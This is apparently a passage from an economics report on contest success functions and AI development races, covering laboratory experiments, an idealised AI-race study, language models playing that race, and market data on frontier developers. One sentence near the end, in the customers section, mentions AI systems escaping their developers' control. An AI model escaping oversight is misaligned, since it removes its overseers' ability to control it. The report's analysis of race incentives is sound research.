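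*A Threshold Interpretation of the Ratio-Form Contest Success Function* generalises the link with patent races. It derives the ratio form as a limit of contests with several rounds and threshold levels of success.

### Luck in performance

The logistic form comes from adding luck to each competitor's effort and giving victory to the highest total:

Yᵢ = eᵢ + θᵢ

Here θᵢ is competitor i's luck, independent of everyone else's. It follows an extreme-value distribution, in which the probability that luck is below z is exp(−exp(−mz)). This distribution often approximates the best result of many attempts, so it is a natural way to model the luck of a lab that tries many ideas and keeps the best.

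The result follows from the patent race. With luck of this kind, exp(−mYᵢ) has the same distribution as the waiting time for a discovery with a hazard rate of exp(meᵢ). The competitor with the highest performance has the shortest wait, so competitor i's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate, exp(meᵢ)/Σexp(meⱼ). Daniel McFadden derived this formula in 1974, and economists use it to model how people choose between alternatives.

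If luck follows a bell curve instead, the result is the probit form, which also depends only on the gap between two competitors. The two forms give similar chances when competitors are close. With m = 5, a lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 73.1% chance of winning under the logistic form and 73.5% under a probit form with the same slope at parity. But when the lead is 1.0, the laggard's chance is 0.7% under the logistic form and only 0.09% under the probit form. Predictions about whether distant laggards should keep racing therefore depend on how often extreme luck is assumed to occur.

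Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, derives the ratio form by multiplying effort by luck, so that Yᵢ = eᵢθᵢ, and assuming that luck follows an inverse exponential distribution, in which the probability that luck is below z is exp(−z^−α). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and the inverse exponential distribution into the extreme-value distribution, so this is the logistic derivation with the logarithm of effort in place of effort.

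An earlier derivation by Hirshleifer and John Riley used exponential luck, which produces a lottery contest between two competitors but not among three. With efforts of 2, 1 and 1, the strongest competitor would win 53% of the time, instead of the 50% a lottery would give. According to Jia and colleagues, the inverse exponential distribution is the only one that gives the ratio form for more than two competitors. This distribution allows for enormous strokes of luck, and its average is infinite when the power is 1 or less.

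A contest's outcome can also be uncertain because competitors don't know the decision-maker's preferences, as in *Foundations for Contest Success Functions* (Corchón and Dahm, 2008). Suppose a government picks whichever of two labs' systems it values more. It values the first at (1 − θ)f(e₁) and the second at θf(e₂), where θ reflects its taste, and each lab thinks every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The government chooses the first lab when θ is below f(e₁)/[f(e₁) + f(e₂)], so that fraction is the first lab's chance of winning, which matches the share rule. If taste adds to a system's value instead of multiplying it, the same approach can produce a difference form. Jia and colleagues note that the method does not generally extend to more than two competitors.

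### What happens as luck disappears

In the logistic derivation, the standard deviation of each competitor's luck is about 1.28/m. When m is 10, it is 0.13, so a lead of 0.2 helps but is not safe. When m is 100, it is 0.013, and the same lead almost always wins. The logistic form approaches the all-pay rule as m grows without limit because the standard deviation falls toward zero. The ratio form also approaches the all-pay rule as α grows, because the inverse exponential luck that multiplies effort converges to 1.

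A modeller can use this to judge whether a value of m is plausible. Gan's decisiveness of 0.075 per month implies a standard deviation of about 17 months for each lab's luck, almost as long as the 18-month takeoff in the model. A modeller who thinks luck moves a lab's position by only a few months would need a much higher value.

A contest success function can approach the all-pay rule without equilibrium behaviour approaching that of an all-pay auction. Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, examine this with a rule they can solve at every level of sensitivity to effort. A contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with their lead in effort until victory is certain. This corresponds to luck with a limited range, which cannot overturn a large enough lead.

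Suppose each unit of lead adds s to the chance of winning, each unit of effort reduces a contestant's payoff by 1, win or lose, and the prize is worth V to both. If sV is below 1, effort reduces the expected payoff, so neither contestant makes any. When s is large, a tiny lead guarantees victory and the contestants randomise their effort, much as bidders randomise their bids in an all-pay auction. Che and Gale show that efforts and payoffs approach those of the auction as s grows, and that differences between contestants still discourage competition when luck plays a small part.

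The all-pay auction is therefore a reasonable approximation when luck plays only a small part. The approximation also holds in the AI race, although its developers do not randomise. In the worked example with enmity at 0.9, two equal developers face a 98% risk under the logistic form with m = 100 and a 100% risk under the all-pay rule.

### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Hirshleifer preferred the difference form for many conflicts partly because, he argued, an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. The difference form's logistic curve is steepest when forces are equal. Under the ratio form, returns to effort start to diminish while the army is still the smaller one. He cited Second World War data in which returns started to diminish close to equal forces. The analyst of those data attributed the small shift from equality to the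 German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

He also wanted a model in which one side could give up. In one of his examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and m is 0.04. Under the logistic form, the first side commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none. The second still keeps 6.7% of the prize, because a victor rarely finds and extracts everything. Under the ratio form, this can't be an equilibrium, since the first side could cut its effort almost to zero and still take everything.

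Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit better than the logistic (difference) form in battles on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the logistic form to fit better where the losing side has places to hide, information is poor and the victor tires.

Hirshleifer himself raised the main objection to the logistic form in a later paper, which Cubel and Sanchez-Pages quote. Because only the difference matters, 1,000 soldiers have the same chance of beating 999 as 3 have of beating 2. In a lottery contest, the 1,000 soldiers would win 50.03% of the time and the 3 soldiers 60%, which seems much more sensible. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages argue that not all difference forms have this flaw, because their own rule avoids it when h is a logarithm.

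Hirshleifer's points about peace and surrender also support headstarts, which allow both outcomes without logistic odds. Suppose f(e) = b + e and both sides value the prize at V. If neither side is making any effort, a side's share initially rises at a rate of 1/(4b) per unit of its own effort, so peace is an equilibrium whenever V is at most 4b.

The argument about larger battalions depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. When the axis shows the logarithm of effort, the ratio form is itself a logistic curve, steepest when the two sides are equal.

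Jia and colleagues add that economists have used the logistic form less because many contests with it have no pure equilibrium. The AI race in the worked example does have one.

### The same contest in different units

Logistic odds in the logarithm of computing power are the same as ratio-form odds in computing power, because exp(m ln C) = C^m. Adding the same amount to everyone's logarithm multiplies everyone's computing power by the same factor, so translation invariance in one unit is scale invariance in the other. More generally, any share rule with positive f is logistic if effort is measured as ln f(e). The share rule is a claim about competition, but the label "logistic" or "ratio" means little unless the modeller specifies the unit of effort.

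Exponential growth turns time into a ratio. If computing power doubles every six months, a lab that is a year behind on the same growth path has a quarter of the leader's computing power at any given date. Gan assumes this growth rate, and also that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles only once a year. His logistic contest can therefore take three equivalent forms:

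| Measure | A one-year lead | Contest success function | Leader's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 12 months | Logistic, m = 0.075 per month | 2.5 to 1 |
| Computing power | 4 times as much | Ratio form, power 0.65 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Research capacity | Twice as much | Ratio form, power 1.3 | 2.5 to 1 |

The conversion applies to labs that follow the same growth path a fixed distance apart. Fudenberg and Koh measure a firm's technology by the time it has spent in the race, so their logistic contest can also be written in ratio form using any quantity that grows exponentially over that time.

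Changing the unit also changes how much performance a lab is assumed to lose by taking precautions. In the logistic race, performance is capability minus safety, x − s. If performance is the logarithm of effective computing power, full precautions reduce that power by 63%, however much the lab has. In the worked lottery contest, full precautions subtract one unit, which is why raising both developers' capabilities made only that contest safer. The two contests' predictions therefore differ partly because of how the loss from precautions is assumed to grow with capability.

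### Testing the axioms against AI development

Independence fails when labs copy one another. Suppose labs B and C both perform at 1.0, and C can copy half of any leader's advantage, for example by training on the outputs of the leader's models. With only B and C racing, their odds are even. If lab A then reaches 1.2, C rises to 1.1. Under logistic odds with m = 5, the odds now favor C over B by 1.65 to 1, although neither has changed its effort. B's odds against C therefore depend on what A does, which independence rules out.

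Copying also makes the contest less decisive. The gap between A and C shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, which has the same effect on their odds as lowering m from 5 to 2.5. If every lab could copy everything immediately, effort would have no effect on who wins, as in Gan's case of immediate open publication. Published research violates independence less when it helps every other lab equally, because those labs' odds against one another then stay the same.

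Shocks shared by only some labs cause a different problem. Suppose three labs are equally strong, but B and C rely on the same supplier and always have identical luck. Lab A then wins half the time and B and C win a quarter each, whereas the share rule would give each lab a third. If C closes, B's chance doubles to 50% and A's stays at 50%, but under consistency both would gain in the same proportion. A chip shortage that lowers every lab's performance by the same amount doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't change who is ahead. Consistency can also fail if the closed lab's staff and computing power all go to one rival.

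AI that speeds up AI research can violate both scale and translation invariance in starting capability. Suppose a lab's annual growth rate equals its current capability, two labs start at 1.0 and 1.1, and a lottery weighted by their capabilities 0.4 years later decides the winner. The labs reach 1.67 and 1.96, which gives the leader a 54% chance. If both start with twice the capability, they reach 10 and 18.3, and the leader's chance rises to 65%, so scale invariance fails. Translation invariance fails even if the final contest is logistic. If both labs start one unit higher, at 2.0 and 2.1, the same initial gap of 0.1 grows to 3.1 instead of 0.3.

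Gan's takeoff model has the same kind of acceleration. At full speed, the first three months bring about 4% of the capability gain and the last three bring half of it, so a three-month lead is a much larger capability gap late in the race than early on. Gan avoids this problem by comparing arrival dates instead of capabilities. But the logistic form then gives a one-month lead the same effect on the chance of winning in a 69-month takeoff as in an 18-month one, even though near the finish the leader gains about 50% more capability per month in the faster takeoff.

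## What contest experiments show

Axioms and assumptions about luck can justify a contest success function, but they cannot show how people behave under it or whether real contests follow it. Laboratory experiments mostly address behaviour, because the experimenter chooses the function and programs a computer to pick the winner with it. A lottery experiment can therefore show that people spend more than equilibrium predicts, but not that research races are lotteries. Testing whether they are requires data from real contests, which are much harder to interpret.

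### The same contest under two functions

Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, ran a contest under both the lottery and all-pay rules. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired participants at random and gave each 15 points. They could spend any whole number of points to try to win a prize of 13 points. In the lottery sessions, which had 66 participants, each person's chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's spending. In the all-pay sessions, which had 50, the higher spender won. Nobody got back what they had spent.

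In the lottery equilibrium, both participants bid 3, and neither can do better by bidding more, whatever the opponent bids. In the all-pay equilibrium, both bid at random between 0 and 12, averaging 6.

| | Lottery: predicted | Lottery: all rounds | Lottery: last ten | All-pay: predicted | All-pay: all rounds | All-pay: last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 3 | 5.05 | 4.50 | 6 | 5.96 | 5.87 |
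| Standard deviation of bids | 0 | 3.30 | 2.84 | 3.74 | 3.78 | 3.89 |
| Pairs that spent more than the prize was worth | 0% | 21% | 13% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

The all-pay rule produced average bids 18% higher than the lottery did over all rounds and 30% higher over the last ten, whereas in equilibrium they would be twice as high. The difference was smaller than predicted because participants overspent in the lottery, while average bids under the all-pay rule almost exactly matched the prediction. One of the five lottery sessions had higher average spending than three of the four all-pay sessions.

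Individual bids fitted the theory less well than average bids did. In the lottery, 3 was the most common bid, but some participants bid as much as 15. Under the all-pay rule, Potters and colleagues rejected the predicted even spread of bids for 43 of the 50 participants.

Many other experiments have found overspending in lottery contests. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed them and found median spending 72% above the equilibrium level. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) reports that in some experiments the contestants together spent more than the prize was worth. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisited data from 30 ratio-form experiments. Earlier analyses of these data had found that overspending increases with the number of contestants.

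Spending in a 1991 experiment by Shogren and Baik came much closer to the equilibrium. Potters and colleagues point out that its participants faced the same opponent repeatedly, which makes it easier for both sides to hold down spending. AI developers also face the same rivals for years, so experiments that pair strangers may overstate how hard developers would compete.

Early experiments concentrated on the lottery contest and provide less evidence about higher powers. Millner and Pratt tested a power of 3 in 1989, but compared the results with a pure-strategy equilibrium that does not exist. When two contestants lose their spending whether they win or not, the equilibrium is in mixed strategies once the power exceeds 2.

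### All-pay contests with more bidders

The close match between predicted and average all-pay bids disappears in larger groups. In *All-pay auctions*, Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) had 120 economics students bid for a prize of 100 points in groups of 4, 8 or 12. Each group played ten rounds together. In equilibrium, a group's total bids average 100 points and exceed that amount about half the time, but in the experiment they exceeded it in 141 of 150 rounds.

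Experience reduced overspending without eliminating it. In groups of four, average total bids fell from 250 points in the first round to 205 in the last. In groups of 12, they fell from 490 to 240. Only four of the 120 students ended with a profit, and 102 lost points.

The theory did better at predicting how many bidders would drop out. In the last round, 20% of bids in groups of four, 50% in groups of eight and 66% in groups of 12 were close to zero. The equilibrium shares are 20%, 50% and 63%. The students had learned to stay out about as often as the theory predicts, but those who still competed bid too much. This supports the prediction that an all-pay race with sunk costs has few active competitors, but not that they spend only what the prize is worth.

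### Why contestants overspend

Sheremeta discusses several explanations, including mistakes, a desire to win for its own sake, concern about how one's earnings compare with others', and distorted perceptions of probability. The shape of the payoff function may also matter, because it determines how much each mistake costs.

In the lottery run by Potters and colleagues, overspending cost participants little. Against an opponent who bids 3, a bid of 3 has an expected profit of 3.5 points, compared with 3.1 for a bid of 5 and 2.25 for a bid of 1. A point was worth five Dutch cents, so bidding 5 instead of 3 lowered a participant's expected earnings by about two cents. Participants who were unsure what to bid would lose less by bidding two points too much than two points too little.

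Mistakes do not fully explain the high bids. Gneezy and Smorodinsky compared their results with a logit equilibrium, a model in which people make errors but make costly ones less often. With a lot of error, the model could account for the early rounds. But it predicts that total bids rise with the number of bidders, and by the last round they no longer did. A taste for gambling could also produce high bids, but only if the participants were implausibly fond of risk.

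Information about rivals can raise spending too. *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* compared lotteries with contests that divide the prize in proportion to spending. When the prize was divided, participants who saw their rivals' choices and earnings spent more in later rounds than those who saw only their own. The equilibrium is the same with or without this information, so a model that assumes equilibrium behaviour would not predict the difference.

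Equilibrium models often predict the wrong level of spending, but they are better at predicting the direction of change. A later review by Sheremeta reports that laboratory evidence supports most of these directional predictions, including that weaker contestants become discouraged. Predictions about whether a change makes a race safer or more dangerous may therefore be more reliable than predictions of the exact risk.

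### Contests decided by a gap

Contest experiments rarely use the logistic form. Most use the ratio form, the all-pay rule or a rank-order tournament. In a rank-order tournament, the computer adds a random number to each participant's effort, and the highest total wins. This makes it a difference-form contest, though usually not a logistic one.

Sheremeta notes that average effort in tournament experiments is close to the equilibrium prediction, a pattern Bull and colleagues first found in 1987. Players may overspend less because the gap between them decides the winner, or because each extra unit of effort tends to cost more than the last in these experiments, whereas every point costs the same in a standard lottery experiment. It is hard to tell which feature brings behaviour closer to equilibrium without an experiment that changes only the function.

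### Estimating the function from real contests

Jia and colleagues discuss three obstacles to estimating a contest success function: poor data, endogeneity and the difficulty of comparing models. Data are poor partly because contestants hide what they do. Potters and colleagues used laboratory experiments because lobbyists rarely reveal what they spend.

Endogeneity means that contestants choose their effort in response to circumstances that also affect their chances. In the worked race, a more capable developer took more precautions than its rival and still won more often. An analyst who could see safety but not capability might conclude that precautions help a developer win, although in the model they always reduce its chances.

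Data that cover a wide range of performance are much more useful for comparing models than many contests at similar levels. With m = 5, the ratio and logistic forms give nearly the same odds when two developers perform at 1.0 and 1.2, so an analyst would need to observe about 2,500 such contests for the difference to be twice its standard error. At 10.0 and 10.2, the two forms give very different odds, and about 20 contests would be enough.

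Researchers can also fit a general function that includes both forms as special cases, instead of testing one against the other. Hwang (2012) did this with data on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Battles suit the method because historians can count the troops on each side and usually identify a winner. But an estimate from battles is weak evidence about AI, where researchers can copy a rival's methods and several companies can profit at once.

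### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a two-company race. In each round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

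The company that had made more progress won 100 points, and companies that tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that lost the race faced no setback, no matter how often it had chosen Unsafe.

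The prize follows the all-pay rule because even the slightest lead wins it. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and both companies always choose Safe. Each expects 59 points, 50 from the prize and a total of nine from the smaller payments made each round. If one company switches to Unsafe for a single round, it finishes half a step ahead and is certain to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this switch adds only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the company's expected payoff to about 99 points.

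Under a lottery based on total progress, the same switch would raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 51.4% and lower the expected payoff to about 56 points. The switch would still raise the expected payoff if the maximum risk were 10%, but not if it were 60%. The incentive to abandon safety in this experiment therefore depends heavily on the contest success function.

The payments in each round are small compared with the final prize and follow a different rule. The companies share four points in proportion to their speed, as in a lottery contest, and a company that chooses Safe loses one point to the cost of its precautions. If one company chooses Unsafe and the other chooses Safe, the unsafe company gets 2.4 points and the safe one is left with 0.6.

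Fernández Domingos and Han calculated equilibria for four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with Safe or Unsafe respectively and then copy the opponent's last move. The table compares these equilibria with 338 participants' average behaviour from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices observed |
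|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 0% | 56% |

Participants responded to risk far less than equilibrium predicts. A planned comparison of the 60% and 90% conditions showed no significant difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also did not predict their choices in the race.

In a simple comparison, unsafe choices were significantly more common in the 10% risk condition. But the researchers added that condition later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

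The 90% condition also gives companies an unusual incentive to lose. Against an opponent that always chooses Unsafe, a company that also always chooses Unsafe expects 6.8 points from nine rounds. If it instead chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on, it stays half a step behind, avoids any setback and keeps 16.6 points. Finishing second would not protect a developer from a catastrophe that affected everyone.

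### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it were then about 2.4 times as high, controlling for race position and their own last move.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the raw data, participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the most detailed statistical model, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the model left out the player's first move.

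The estimated effect reverses in other situations. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 19% higher odds of another Unsafe choice. In a simpler model that estimated one average effect of position, a lead was also associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, though not significantly at the 5% level. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these analyses as exploratory and warn against interpreting the results as causal.

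Even a firm finding that laggards take more risks would not be enough to identify which contest success function applies, because the laggard in the worked race was less careful under the ratio form, the logistic form and the all-pay rule. An experiment would need to vary the function, as Potters and colleagues did, and also put safety at stake.

### The evolutionary model behind the experiment

The experiment adapts a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A safe developer needs W rounds to reach the final goal, while an unsafe one is s times as fast and needs W/s. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together share it. In each round they also divide a smaller benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability p.

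The developers do not calculate an equilibrium. Each has a fixed strategy, and developers tend to copy strategies that earn more. Han and colleagues then ask which strategy becomes common in a large population. In a short race the final prize dominates, so the smaller benefits barely matter. Measured in units of B/W, the payoffs per round are approximately:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
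|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Developers are better off if everyone is safe when ½ exceeds (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Safety is the strategy more likely to take over the population when it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires ½ to exceed (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them a dilemma zone, where developers would all do better with safety but unsafe development spreads. Below 33%, the developers themselves do better by taking the risk. Above 78%, safety spreads without regulation.

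The dilemma zone depends on the all-pay prize. Suppose instead that when the faster developer finishes, the two divide the prize in proportion to speed, as they would on average in a lottery contest. A safe developer facing an unsafe one then receives s/(1 + s) per round instead of nothing, and the unsafe developer expects (1 − p)s²/(1 + s). Safety is now better for the developers as a group when p > 1 − 1/s, and it spreads under the same condition, so the dilemma zone disappears at every speed.

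In a very long race, the benefits in each round outweigh the final prize, and Han and colleagues find that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking instead of safety. For example, suppose each round's benefit b is 4, precautions cost 1, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and regulators catch half of all unsafe choices and cancel that round's benefit. Safe development then beats always being unsafe at any level of risk p, although when p is below one third, developers would earn more if they were all unsafe.

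Han and colleagues attribute the difference between short and long races to their time scale, but the contest success function also changes, from mainly an all-pay prize in short races to mainly lottery-style sharing in long ones. Their welfare measure counts only the developers' own earnings, so it does not directly support taking risks that could harm the public.

Two models with the same contest success function can predict different levels of safety because their developers compete with and learn from different rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of race but let developers compete only with their neighbours in a network. The results barely changed when every developer had the same number of neighbours, but unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many more connections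 than the rest.

### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had language models play the two-company race from the experiment with human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Over whole races, the models also differed widely in how they responded to the maximum risk of a setback.

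| Model | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its choices were much closer to the equilibrium in both conditions than human choices were, but this does not show that the model worked out the equilibrium.

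Position had no consistent effect on how often players chose Unsafe in races with three to five players. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the rates were 63% for leaders and 50% for players in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that reckless players had moved into the lead because Unsafe choices are faster. The effect of position among human players is hard to interpret for the same reason.

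The instructions often affected the models' choices more than the race did. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose Unsafe between 0% and about 33% of the time, depending on the story used to present the same rules. These results may help predict how AI agents would act in a simulated race, but they are poor evidence of how the companies that build those agents would act.

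### When the stake is safety

Participants in the lottery and all-pay experiments bid money, so applying the evidence on overspending to AI safety requires an inference. In *Contests with money and time* (2018), participants instead bid time for the chance to leave the laboratory early. But bidders give up their money or time whether or not they win, while a developer in the worked race is harmed by its own reduced safety only if it wins.

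If people overspend because they enjoy winning, the effect on safety depends on whether they would still enjoy a win that ended in disaster. The average lottery bid of 5.05 points matches the equilibrium bid if winning is worth about 55% more than the prize. The next table shows the worked race with a bonus of that size, either for a safe win only or for any win.

| Race | No bonus | Bonus for a safe win only | Bonus for any win |
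|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, enmity 0.5 | 20% risk | 25% risk | 42% risk |
| Lottery contest, enmity 0.9 | 31% risk | 32% risk | 50% risk |
| Logistic form with m = 2, enmity 0.9 | 0% risk | 0% risk | 50% risk |

A bonus for a safe win matters little when enmity is high, because the developer has almost nothing to gain from a rival's success. A bonus for any win, safe or not, is much more dangerous and can make a completely safe logistic race reckless. Probably no one would enjoy a victory that ends in human extinction, but a company might well take pride in being first with a product that later causes a smaller disaster.

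If people overspend because they make mistakes, the contest success function affects which mistakes reduce their payoff least. In the lottery contest with enmity at 0.9, a developer loses 3.7% of its expected payoff by setting its safety 0.1 too low and 5.1% by setting it 0.1 too high. Under the logistic form with m = 3.2, which has the same equilibrium, the losses are 2.2% and 2.0%. Mistakes would therefore tend to make the lottery race more dangerous but would not push the logistic race strongly in either direction. When the equilibrium is full safety, any mistake reduces safety because safety cannot go higher.

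Participants in the AI race experiment chose Safe in 36% to 44% of decisions when the equilibrium was constant Unsafe development, and chose Unsafe in 56% of decisions when the equilibrium was constant safety. These results are a reason not to assume that developers always take more risk than equilibrium predicts. If real developers respond as weakly to incentives, they would take less risk in an all-pay race than the models predict, and would still take some risk in a race that the models predict to be completely safe.

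## Which function fits competition between frontier AI developers

Most models of an AI race have one prize and one contest success function. Real developers compete for customers and race to build a transformative system first, while their governments compete for power. A three-month lead may matter a great deal in one of these contests and very little in another, so a single function is unlikely to fit them all.

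| Contest | What counts as effort | Prize | Who gets it | Closest function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and revenue | Model quality, price, distribution | Profits, earned month by month | Several companies share it | Ratio or logistic shares, with moderate decisiveness |
| First arrival at a transformative system | Research talent and compute | Being first, and whatever follows from that | One developer, though others may arrive soon after | Patent-race form, steeper if progress is predictable |
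| Advantage between states | Compute, chip supply, adoption at home and abroad | Military power and influence over global rules | Both sides, unless one lead runs away | Shares at first, close to the all-pay rule after a runaway lead |

### Customers

Under the all-pay rule, the developer with the best product would take the whole market. In October 2026, no developer clearly had the best product. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, up from 157 for the Google model released in early September.

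Business customers are also split among developers. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that in October, 44.8% of businesses using Ramp, a company that handles business spending, paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on this measure only in May, by 41% to 39%, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Syzov also notes that Ramp's customers lean towards the technology industry.

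These percentages are not market shares. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. The shares that a contest success function assigns have to add up to 100%, so shares of spending would be a better test of it than counts of customers. But a few large buyers can change shares of spending substantially, because Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn in these data.

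Which developer leads depends on the measure. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey of 162 enterprises that named a main platform for building AI agents. OpenAI was the main platform for 33%, Google for 24% and Anthropic for 11%. Capability alone does not explain Google's second place, because its models were further from the frontier in August than in October. Its existing business customers may have helped. The weighted ratio form allows for such an advantage, unlike a rule based only on capability.

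Consumers readily switch between AI providers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) finds from US card payments that the major providers keep between 20% and 45% of their paying customers from one year to the next. Switching rises around major model releases. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the data exclude free users and enterprise accounts. YipitData, a data vendor, found more loyalty among people who were already paying only for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% were still subscribed, which would be about 65% after a year if people kept leaving at the same rate.

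When customers can switch easily, the contest is more decisive on any given day, because a slightly better model attracts many of them. But arriving early is less valuable, because those customers leave when a rival releases something better. Suppose one developer leads for three months of the year and ties with its only rival for the other nine. Even if every customer moved to the leader immediately, it would earn only 62.5% of the year's revenue. A market can therefore follow the all-pay rule at each moment and still divide the year's prize fairly evenly.

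Turnover among AI models is fast. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks, according to data from the web-hosting company Vercel. Some of that movement is probably between models from the same developer, so the figure overstates how quickly developers lose customers to one another.

Closer competition also shrinks the prize, which here is the profit developers compete for. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers are very sensitive to price and see AI services as increasingly close substitutes, which should limit what providers can charge. Suppose two equal developers earn $20 billion in profit between them, and a small improvement by one would win it another 5% of the market, worth $1 billion. If customers came to see the products as twice as close, the same improvement would win another 10%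 of the market. But in a standard logit model of demand where everyone buys from one of the two, price competition would also halve total profits to $10 billion, so the improvement would still be worth $1 billion. So higher decisiveness in this market doesn't necessarily strengthen the incentive to race.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) find that American consumers already gain substantially more from generative AI than its sellers earn in revenue. The commercial prize is therefore much smaller than the technology's value to society, and falling prices may keep it that way. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens, the units of text that models process, fell 21% in a month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes customers choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Customers still pay for quality,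 though. In October, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in the Ramp data.

Customers may also pay for safety, which the race models treat only as something that reduces performance. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American think tank, argues that businesses and governments tend to be more risk-averse than consumers. If their demand for safe products made up for half of the performance lost to precautions, the risk of disaster in the worked logistic race with m = 5 and enmity at 0.9 would fall from 56% to 11%. Demand can have this effect only for safety that customers can judge. They can notice an unreliable product, but they have little way of knowing whether a developer's internal systems might escape its control.

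### First arrival

The race to be first resembles a patent race, but the simple patent-race model fits a search for one breakthrough better than it fits steady scaling. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, relies on the finding that AI models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The more of these predictable improvements a transformative system requires, the less luck affects who builds it first.

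Data on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how much luck remains. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long it took an open-weight model to match a given score after a closed model first reached it.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
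| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The average lag is 107 days, with a standard deviation of 46 days. If the variation is luck and follows a logistic distribution, decisiveness is about 1.2 per month, and a lab that is usually 107 days behind would arrive first about once in 70 attempts. At Gan's fitted decisiveness of 0.075 per month, the same lab would win 43% of the time. The two values are compatible because Gan's function gives the chance of winning the commercial prize rather than of arriving first, and a lab that is almost sure to arrive second could still have a good chance of leading the market.

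Five flagship releases from several developers are a very small sample. A lab that learns from a rival's released model cannot overtake that rival this way, so these lags also overstate how secure the leader would be against a rival with its own ideas. Closed labs often trail one another by less. Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index six weeks after Anthropic released it. With decisiveness at 1.2 per month, a six-week lead gives the leader odds of only about 5 to 1.

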